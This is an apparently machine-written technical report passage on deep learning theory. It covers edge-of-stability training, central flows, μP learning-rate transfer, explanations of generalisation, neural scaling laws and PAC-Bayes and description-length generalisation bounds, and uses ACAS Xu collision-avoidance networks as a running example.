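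The rise in sharpness is also evidence against using the kernel regime as a model of ordinary training. In the infinite-width kernel limit, the curvature barely changes, so the sharpness should not rise. It rose less in wider networks, as the theory predicts, but it rose dramatically in standard networks on CIFAR-10. Simon and colleagues list the cause of the rise in realistic networks as an open problem.

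Theorists understand better why the oscillations don't blow up. Consider the loss ½sx², where s and x are both weights. The curvature in the x direction is s, and the derivative with respect to s is ½x², whatever the sign of x. So while x jumps back and forth, every step lowers s by ½ηx². The wider the oscillation, the faster the curvature drops, until the oscillation starts to die down. Damian and others showed in 2023 that the same feedback works in networks in general. If the weights oscillate by an amount x around an average position θ̄ in the sharpest direction u, and S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

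∇R̂(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇R̂(θ̄) + x S(θ̄) u + ½x² ∇S(θ̄)

The middle term produces the oscillation and averages out to zero, but the last term doesn't, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. A quadratic approximation of the loss leaves out the last term, so it wrongly predicts divergence.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the argument rigorous for a simple function they built for the purpose, proving that training from a large region of starting points ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

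The learning rate therefore affects both which solution training finds and how quickly. In the two-weight network, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and sharpness a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this feedback into an equation that makes numerical predictions. They gave up on tracking each oscillation and followed the average path instead. When one direction is unstable, that path obeys

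dθ/dt = −η [∇R̂(θ) + ½σ² ∇S(θ)]

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. To find σ², they require the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η, and only one value does this:

σ² = 2 ∇S·(−∇R̂) / ‖∇S‖²

When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. When several directions are unstable at once, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The central flow predicts the averaged path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. With one unstable direction, the smoothed loss is the loss on the averaged path plus σ²/η. The loss on the averaged path never goes up, and the oscillation causes the jumps, which explains how training can make steady progress while the loss jumps around. Cohen and colleagues tested the predictions on six architectures, including a transformer, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a sorting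 task. The averaged path and the predicted network outputs generally stayed close to the real ones.

They derived similar flows for RMSProp, an optimiser that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large, and for a simpler version that uses one step size for all weights. RMSProp is the popular optimiser Adam without momentum (a running average of past gradients). When they switched off the push towards lower curvature in the RMSProp flow, training unexpectedly slowed, because it moved into sharper regions where RMSProp had to take smaller steps.

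The derivation is heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental. The derivation covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, without momentum, whereas practical training mostly uses small random batches (SGD). During SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although large steps and small batches keep it lower. The approximation is less accurate with large learning rates, cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) and ReLU units, which the ACAS Xu networks use. A loss that never rises along the averaged path needn't reach zero, so central flows do not replace the convergence proof of the kernel regime.

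### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

The best-known practical result of this research is a rule for setting the learning rate. Developers choose the learning rate before training, usually by trying several values, which is too expensive for the largest models. They would like to tune a small network and reuse the value in a large one, but this fails with the standard set-up because the best learning rate shrinks as the network gets wider.

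The reason is that random numbers and training updates add up differently. Suppose a hidden unit sums N inputs of ordinary size. Its initial weights are random, with size about 1/√N, so the terms mostly cancel and the total is about √N × 1/√N = 1. Training updates don't cancel, because the gradient changes every weight in the direction that moves the sum the same way. If an optimiser such as Adam changes each weight by about η, the sum changes by about Nη. To keep this change the same size at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/N.

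The maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, works this out for every layer. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) lists three quantities that must keep a constant size as the width grows: the signals entering each layer at the start of training, and the network's output and its features during training. For hidden layers, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives an initial variance of 1/N and a learning rate of η₀/N, where N is the width and η₀ doesn't depend on it. A network 16 times wider than the one used for tuning therefore uses a sixteenth of the tuned learning rate in those layers. Other layers and optimisers have different exponents.

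μP extends the mean-field idea to deep networks. Simon and colleagues report that every choice of exponents for which training neither blows up nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits, one with frozen features and the other, which μP gives, with changing features.

*Tensor Programs V*, the 2022 paper that introduced the transfer method, compared transformers of different widths on the WikiText-2 text dataset. The best learning rate fell as width grew with the standard set-up, but stayed nearly constant with μP. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, the original work validated the method on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and a 2024 study by Lingle tested it up to 10 billion.

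Researchers are still working out why learning-rate transfer under μP succeeds at the widths people use. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave the first proof of transfer, for linear networks. It shows that, at any given training step, the best learning rate under μP approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows, while under the standard set-up it approaches zero. This result describes a limit, but transfer saves money only if the best rate has nearly settled by the width of the small network used for tuning. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that it does settle early, because a few statistics of the network's matrices largely determine the best learning rate, and these statistics stabilise quickly as the width grows.

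*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that settings tuned on a small model transfer to a wider one mainly in the early part of training. To make the transfer last, developers also have to adjust weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* therefore overstates when it says that tuning a small model guarantees good settings for a wider one.

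### What a single run will produce

Suppose developers retrain an ACAS Xu network with a new random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They would like to know in advance how much its advisories will change.

The kernel regime has an exact answer. At infinite width K is the same for every seed, so two trained networks differ only because they started as different functions. Let Δ(x) be the difference between their initial outputs at x, and let Δ_train list that difference on the training inputs. After training, the difference at x is

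Δ(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ Δ_train

In the infinite-width limit studied by Jacot and colleagues, two networks trained from different seeds agree on the training inputs but usually disagree elsewhere. They also give the statistical distribution of the initial functions, so we can calculate how large the disagreement typically is. In the mean-field limit, the density of units follows the same path for every seed, so all runs end with the same function. Real networks have finite widths and changing features, and we can't use either calculation to predict how much two of them will disagree.

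A central flow starts from one set of initial weights, so it follows an individual run. But it requires so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could produce one only for small networks, and it leaves out the randomness of small batches. They also describe the oscillations at the edge of stability as highly sensitive to initial conditions and often chaotic when several directions are unstable.

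Predicting average behaviour, as Simon and colleagues propose, would not tell us how a network behaves on a particular input either. They cite studies in which networks trained from different seeds developed similar internal representations, although how similar depends on the measure used. Even networks with very similar representations could disagree on some inputs. Two ACAS Xu networks could have the same training loss and sharpness and still give opposite turn advisories in an encounter where the two best scores are almost equal. For networks of ordinary width, none of these theories limits the number of such encounters.

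## Why do networks that can memorise noise still generalise?

Low empirical risk is useful only if the population risk is low too. The traditional reason to expect this was limited capacity. If a family of functions is too small to fit arbitrary data, a member that fits real data probably captures a real pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image networks have enough capacity to fit arbitrary data, yet still generalise when trained on real data.

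### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained each network on the original data and again on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate. Random labels have no connection to the images, so nothing a network learns from them can help it label new images. The table gives results without regularisation (extra measures against overfitting, such as weight decay).

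| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
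| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

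Suppose a generalisation bound depends only on the family of functions and the number of examples. It must then hold for random labels as well as true ones. For the small Inception network it has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points, so it can't explain why the gap on true labels was only 14. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, shows the problem directly. For functions with values between −1 and 1 it is

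E [max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ)]

where each sᵢ is 1 or −1 at random. This is the family's ability to match random labels, and a family that can match them all scores 1, the highest possible value. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, doesn't help either, because it takes no account of the labels.

Limited capacity doesn't explain generalisation, even when training uses regularisation. With weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with just one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For their CIFAR-10 images that comes to 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network had 16 times as many. An explanation therefore has to involve the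 data, or which of the many possible fits training finds.

### The smallest fit and double descent

When a linear model w·x has more weights than examples, gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from w = 0, finds the exact fit with the smallest norm (length). Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so w is always a combination of those inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels. Any other exact fit adds a component perpendicular to every training input, which makes w longer. The loss has no penalty on the norm, so the small norm results from gradient descent and the zero start, a simple case of implicit bias.

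Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how well the fit with the smallest weights predicts as the number of weights grows. They used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a model with N fixed random features and N trainable weights. As N grew, the test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. At N = 10,000, where an exact fit first becomes possible, the model had no predictive ability. Beyond that point the error fell again, below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent.

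A single training example shows the mechanism. If its label is 1 and its only feature is 0.1, the weight must be 10, and an error of 0.1 in the label changes the weight by 1. With a second feature of value 1, the smallest exact fit has weights of about 0.1 and 0.99, and the same error changes neither weight by more than 0.1. At the peak there is only one exact fit, even if its weights are very large, but extra features allow fits with smaller weights. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

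Belkin and colleagues saw the same curve in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in a network with one hidden layer. The network had ten outputs and was trained on 4,000 digits, and its error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. For networks, the curve is an observation, and the small norm is a conjectured explanation for it. They estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters, but Inception V3 came close with far fewer, so counting parameters doesn't reliably locate the peak.

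A small norm isn't a reliable sign of low test error either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

The ACAS Xu networks are in the classical part of the curve. They have far fewer parameters than the lookup table has entries, so they can't memorise it. Their limited capacity can help explain their average accuracy, but we can't use it to find the entries they get wrong.

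### When overfitting is harmless

How can a model fit noisy labels exactly without ruining its predictions? Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answered this for the smallest exact fit in linear regression. Let the labels be θ*·x plus noise of variance σ², and let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. After setting aside the k largest, define two effective ranks:

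r_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ μᵢ) / μ_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ μᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ μᵢ²

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Unless k* is itself comparable to n, fitting the noise raises the population risk, up to constant factors, by

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

Bartlett and colleagues call the covariance benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all tend to zero as n grows. The data must have few important directions, far more than n unimportant directions with similar variances, and a total variance that is small compared with n. The small total variance keeps the fit from distorting the true signal.

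With n = 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million, so the expression equals 0.011σ². The fit absorbs the noise in the million low-variance directions. In those directions, two different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the noise memorised at one training input affects the prediction at a new input by only about a thousandth of its size. The thousand effects have random signs, so their total variance is 1,000 × 0.001² × σ² = 0.001σ², which is the n/R_{k*} term.

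A thousand directions of equal variance are too few to absorb the noise without harming predictions, and the excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ². With infinitely many directions and a fixed covariance, whether overfitting is benign depends sensitively on how the variances μ_k decay. If μ_k is k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. In finite-dimensional spaces with many more dimensions than examples, it is benign for a much wider range of spectra.

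The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this assumption fails even for networks in the kernel regime. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) adds that if the average label isn't a linear function of the input, the smallest exact fit generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor. "Benign" also refers to average loss. The fitted model still gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training input and, if it is continuous, nearly the same wrong answer at points very close to that input.

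### The maximum-margin bias

Classification needs a different analysis, because the logistic loss has no minimum when a linear classifier can separate the classes. Making the weights longer always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which they grow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example, the labels yᵢ are 1 or −1, and ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The boundary that ŵ defines is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This distance is the margin.

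The bias comes from the exponential tail of the loss. An example with yᵢ w·xᵢ = m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example at m = 5 contributes about 148 times as much as one at m = 10. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary determine almost the whole gradient and turn w towards ŵ.

The turning is very slow. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance between the two directions shrinks like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest this is why test results can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. The bias also depends on the optimiser, and Adam's is different.

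The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the theorem helps with generalisation because standard bounds guarantee that linear classifiers with a large margin do well on new data. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended a version of the theorem to deep networks whose output scales as a power of the weights. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), they also saw the margin grow during training on MNIST and CIFAR. For a linear classifier, changing a training example by less than the margin cannot flip the answer. This distance guarantee does not cover new inputs, which may be much closer to the boundary.

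### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory takes a Bayesian approach. It starts with a prior distribution φ over the parameters and gives more weight to parameters that predict the data well. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the total weight. As stated in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), in this report's symbols,

Fₙ = −log ∫ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | θ) φ(θ) dθ = n Lₙ(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

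Here Lₙ(θ₀) is the average loss at the best parameters θ₀, λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called its multiplicity, and the last term stays bounded in probability. The two leading terms are nLₙ(θ₀) and λ log n.

If good parameters are those whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum, their share of parameter space shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε falls. When the data determine both weights of a two-weight model, the good region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. In general, a model whose d parameters are all determined by the data has λ = d/2. But in the network f(x) = abx with target x, every pair with ab = 1 fits the target exactly. The good region is a strip around that curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) therefore presents λ as the correct way to count a network's effective parameters.

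*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines λ for the region around a single solution, which lets us compare solutions. If two regions have the same loss but one has λ = 50 and the other λ = 100, their free energies differ by 50 × 13.8 ≈ 691 at a million examples, and the Bayesian posterior favours the region with the lower λ by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as internal model selection. If the region with the higher λ instead has an average loss 0.001 lower, the posterior switches to favouring it at about 670,000 examples, because nL grows faster than λ log n. The preferred solution can therefore change abruptly as data accumulate.

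This theory allows for different weights producing the same function, which classical statistics does not. But it describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas SGD returns a single network. The formula also holds for a fixed network as the number of data points n grows large, whereas *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out that generalisation is puzzling only when there is little data relative to what the network can express. Computing λ is also hard, though *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) derives it for special cases such as deep linear networks.

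A low λ also doesn't mean that a function is simple in any absolute sense. The models wx and w³x both represent the zero function at w = 0, but λ is ½ in the first and ⅙ in the second. Defenders of the theory can reply that a theory of networks should measure what is easy for a given network to represent. This is reasonable if trained networks end up at solutions with low λ, which only experiments can establish.

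### Is any of this special to deep learning?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models are not mysterious or unique to neural networks. He explains them all by a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the model can represent almost any function but favours simpler ones among those that fit the data equally well. His main example is a polynomial of order 150 with the penalty Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², where γ > 1 and wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, which penalises higher powers more heavily. The fitted polynomial is almost a line when the data lie on a line, but it can also fit pure noise.

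Wilson also repeats the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic kernel method. The Gaussian process fits every label, and its test accuracy falls gradually as he randomises more of them. He traces double descent to work by Opper and others in 1989. For the theory, he uses a variant of the finite-family bound that replaces the logarithm of the number of functions with ln(1/P(f)). P(f) is the weight we give function f before seeing the data, with more weight for functions with short descriptions. A network that has memorised random labels has no short description, so the bound distinguishes it from a network that has learned a pattern.

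He even doubts that the optimiser matters much. He cites experiments by Geiping and others in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as SGD, and by Chiang and others in which drawing random weights until the loss was low gave competitive results. If this holds for large networks, most low-loss settings generalise well and the training path matters less. That would fit singular learning theory's emphasis on volume better than it would fit explanations that rely on the bias of gradient descent. But random guessing is far too slow to test this at scale.

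Wilson is right that these phenomena aren't unique to deep networks. Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests, and the clearest proofs are about linear models. Wilson does say that learning features sets deep networks apart from most other methods, and that it's an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simplicity.

However, a general bias towards simplicity does not determine which function a network learns. Suppose the training data are y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The simplest polynomial through both points is y = x. If low frequencies count as simple, the simplest fit using cosines is y = ½ − ½ cos(πx). At x = 2 the polynomial gives 2 and the cosine gives 0. Both fit the data perfectly, so to predict the network's output at x = 2 we need to know which kind of simplicity the training method favours.

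In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tried to measure the bias towards simple functions in networks that learn functions of a few yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs allow 2¹²⁸ such functions. They estimated how often random weights produce functions of different complexity, combined this with how well the functions fit the data, and accurately predicted which ones SGD would find. The bias depended on the architecture, and it helped because the data were structured. Nobody can do the same calculation for a large image or language network.

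The simplicity bias can also be wrong for the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) trains networks with activation functions adapted to each dataset, and identifies tasks where the usual bias of ReLU networks isn't the best one. A collision-avoidance table is a more complicated function if the right advisory changes in a narrow region. A small network that smooths over this region computes a simpler function with almost the same average loss, but gives the wrong advisory there.

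### Predicting the average loss

Developers can often predict the average loss without knowing which function training will find. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes neural scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation. For n training examples and a large enough network, a common form is

L(n) = L∞ + A n^(−α)

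where L∞ is the loss that more data can't remove. Simon and colleagues list these laws alongside those of Kepler and Boyle, as simple regularities in measurable quantities.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the exponent α from the frequency of patterns in the data. Let the k-th most common pattern occur with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a > 1. After n examples, the network has met patterns with a frequency above roughly 1/n, which means the first n^(1/a) of them. Adding up the frequencies of the rest gives a total proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a), and so

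α = (a − 1)/a

For a = 1.5, the formula gives an exponent of 0.333, and the fitted value is 0.340. Suppose the removable part of the loss, A n^(−α), is 0.50 with one million examples. With 100 million, it would be 0.50 × 100^(−0.34) ≈ 0.104 using the fitted exponent, or 0.108 using the derived one. At the fitted exponent, halving the removable loss takes about 7.7 times as much data.

Across five values of a, from 1.3 to 2.1, the average error in α was about 0.015. All five fitted exponents were higher than predicted, which suggests a systematic error. At a = 2.1 the difference was 0.026, which would make the formula's prediction of the removable loss 43% too high after a millionfold increase in data.

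Theorists disagree about where the exponents come from. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the power law for word frequencies, and derives a scaling law for the loss, but not the exact exponents seen in practice. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. From these two statistics alone, with no adjustable parameters, they predict how loss falls as training data increases. The predictions closely matched the results for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models they trained on the text datasets TinyStories and WikiText.

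*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that the exponents depend on general features, such as the softmax function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and that the details of the data change only the coefficient A. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in *Effective Frontiers*, where the exponent rose from 0.24 to 0.55 as the data changed. Researchers have not yet settled whether exponents vary as much between realistic language datasets. The dispute matters for extrapolation because an exponent measured on one dataset applies to another only if the data don't affect it.

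### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted behaviour

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only an average. In the pattern model with a = 1.5, a million examples cover roughly the 10,000 most common patterns, and a billion cover roughly the million most common. The removable loss falls tenfold, but the formula gives only the total frequency of the remaining patterns, which may include the rare encounter in which a wrong advisory causes a collision.

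The share of tasks a model completes without a mistake also depends on how its errors cluster. Suppose each task takes 20 steps and the model gets 99% of all steps right. If its errors are independent, it completes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of tasks. If they all fall in the same 1% of tasks, it completes 99%.

Networks with the same training loss can also compute different functions. Wilson describes mode connectivity, the discovery that paths of near-zero training loss connect networks trained from different starting weights. Networks along such a path make different predictions on test inputs.

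## How tight are generalisation bounds, and what do they certify?

Unlike a scaling law, a generalisation bound is proved. The finite-family bound was vacuous for a large network because it treated every setting of the weights alike. The bound can be much lower if the penalty for each network depends only on the length of that network's own description.

### The description-length bound

Before seeing any data, fix a code in which each network h has a description of K(h) bits and no description is the beginning of another. For any such code, the values 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1. For a single network chosen in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

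Pr[R(h) − R̂(h) > ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Now allow network h a failure probability of δ·2^(−K(h)). Setting the right-hand side equal to this allowance and solving for ε gives

ε(h) = √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The allowances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every network h, including the one that training picks, has a generalisation gap of at most ε(h). Wilson uses this version of the finite-family bound, with the weight P(h) set to 2^(−K(h)).

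A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to store. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, its generalisation bound is about 1,360 percentage points, which is vacuous. If the network compresses to 8,000 bits, the bound falls to 21.5 percentage points.

A held-out test set gives a much tighter bound without any theory of learning. The network is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so K drops out of the formula, and 10,000 test examples give a margin of √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points. A bound from the 60,000 training examples would be this tight only if the network could be described in about 21 bits. Picking the best of 1,000 finished networks on the same test set widens the margin only to 2.2 points.

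When errors are rare, an exact calculation gives an even tighter bound. This bound is the largest error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability δ. If a network gets 50 of 10,000 test examples wrong, its true error rate is below about 0.63% with 95% confidence.

For ACAS Xu, the lookup table gives the right answer for any input, so developers can generate as many test encounters as they like. Bounds from training data are more useful where labelled data are scarce. They also cover every network at once and might explain why trained networks generalise, which a test score can't do.

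### Bounds that grow with more data

After Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments, many theorists replaced the parameter count in their bounds with norms, such as the size of the weight matrices or the distance the weights move during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter measured how these bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, one image at a time, until each network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin.

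The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images. The distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors grew in proportion to n. Two well-known bounds have these quantities in the numerator, and so they grew like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error was 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were 4.8 times larger. This growth was less of a problem when training used larger batches. A bound based on counting parameters, however large, shrinks like 1/√n.

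Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, a method that bounds the generalisation gap for every function in a family at once, on the same training set. A linear classifier shows how this can fail. Let each input have one signal coordinate, equal to 0.022 times the label (1 or −1), and a million random noise coordinates that form a vector of length about 1. One step of gradient descent from zero on 1,000 examples makes the weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

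On a new input, the signal contributes about 1,000 × 0.022² ≈ 0.5 in favour of the correct label. The noise vectors of different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the noise contributes only about 0.03 in either direction, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the signals and labels alone, gives a set that was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. But the classifier gets every example in this reversed set wrong, because the memorised noise now contributes −1 and the total is about −0.5.

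Conversely, for any training set we draw, training on its reversed version would have produced a classifier that has almost no population risk but gets all of our examples wrong. A bound on the size of the gap that holds for every classifier training might produce must cover this one too, so it can't be much below 100%.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved failures of this kind for a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with frozen hidden weights. The best possible uniform bound was nearly vacuous even when it covered only the classifiers that training produces, all of which had tiny test errors. They left open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can fail to show why one algorithm generalises on one distribution,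 even though classical theory shows that it is necessary for learnability.

In the example, we can remove the memorised noise by switching to a classifier that uses only the sign of the signal coordinate. This classifier takes 21 bits to describe, 20 to identify the coordinate and one for the direction, so the description-length bound limits its generalisation gap to 9.4 percentage points. But this guarantee applies to the simplified classifier, not the one that training produced. Most non-vacuous bounds for real networks involve a similar substitution.

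### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace a single network with a randomised one. Choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and let training produce another distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus random noise. Each prediction uses weights freshly drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

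where KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q(h)/P(h))] measures how far Q has moved from P. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If Q is a single network with P(h) = 2^(−K), then KL is K ln 2, which brings back the description-length bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

Weights that tolerate noise need fewer nats. Writing out a 32-bit weight takes 22.2 nats. If P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that needs to be 1, give or take 0.1, takes only 2.3 nats, and a weight that works just as well when drawn from P takes none. But with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, keeping the margin to 0.2 limits the total to about 4,800 nats. For a million weights, that averages 0.005 nats each, so nearly all of their distributions have to stay very close to P.

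In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds by optimising Q, the distribution over network weights, but only for small randomised networks. In 2019, Zhou and others used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, but these bounds also apply to a modified network rather than the one originally trained.

A better choice of P can make the bound much tighter. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a network on 20% of their MNIST training data, centred P on the result and used the remaining data for the bound. The KL divergence between Q and P was then only 4.68 nats, and the bound on the randomised network's error was 2.28%, compared with a measured 0.82%. The bound is valid because P doesn't depend on the data used to compute it, but most of the learning happens on the first 20% of the data, and the KL term doesn't count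 that learning.

### Back to the original network

Bazinet and colleagues also found a way to transfer such guarantees to the original, unmodified network f. They bound the error of a simpler surrogate h and add a bound on how often the two disagree:

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[f and h give different labels]

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The bounds hold with 99% confidence and vary with the surrogate. They ranged from 1.79% to 21.50% for an MNIST network with a test error of 0.50%, and from 17.36% to 81.72% for a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%. A norm-based bound for the MNIST network was about 300 million per cent.

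A network can be more accurate than its surrogate and still have a higher error bound, because every disagreement between the two raises its bound, even where the surrogate is wrong. One CIFAR-10 surrogate consisted of a network trained on half the data and an adjustment that took only about 30 bytes to describe. Its measured error was 14.95% and its bound was 20.15%. The original network made far fewer errors, but its bound was 35.06%.

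The tightest results came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and checked on the rest, which is an indirect test-set bound. If someone labelled 10,000 new digits and the MNIST network got 50 wrong, the direct test-set bound would be about 0.7% at the same confidence. The surrogate method has the advantage of needing no new labels.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks without using a surrogate. For one network with a test error of 20.3%, they give a bound of 30.0%. However, the margin their formula adds to the training error depends on how the training images spread over 200 regions, not on the network. With their simplest choice of regions, this margin is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks.

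The same margin would apply to the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels. Its training error was 4.8%, so the bound on its test error would be about 41%, but its actual test error was 99.89%. The theorem therefore can't be correct as stated. The proof treats the training data as a fresh random sample even after the trained network is known, which is wrong for a network that has memorised that data.

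### Language models

The usual loss of a language model is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so theorists cap it by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the predictions. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so only whole documents count as independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Lotfi and others obtained non-vacuous bounds in 2024, but only by compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which Finzi and colleagues say "cripples model performance".

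Finzi and colleagues therefore follow later work by Lotfi and others in counting tokens. They keep every context in the training text as it is, imagine drawing the next token again, and bound the average loss on the redrawn tokens. For a model with N parameters, each rounded to b bits, and D training tokens, the bound is

empirical loss + C ln V + s√C + √(2C) + rounding loss, with C ≈ (N/D) b ln 2

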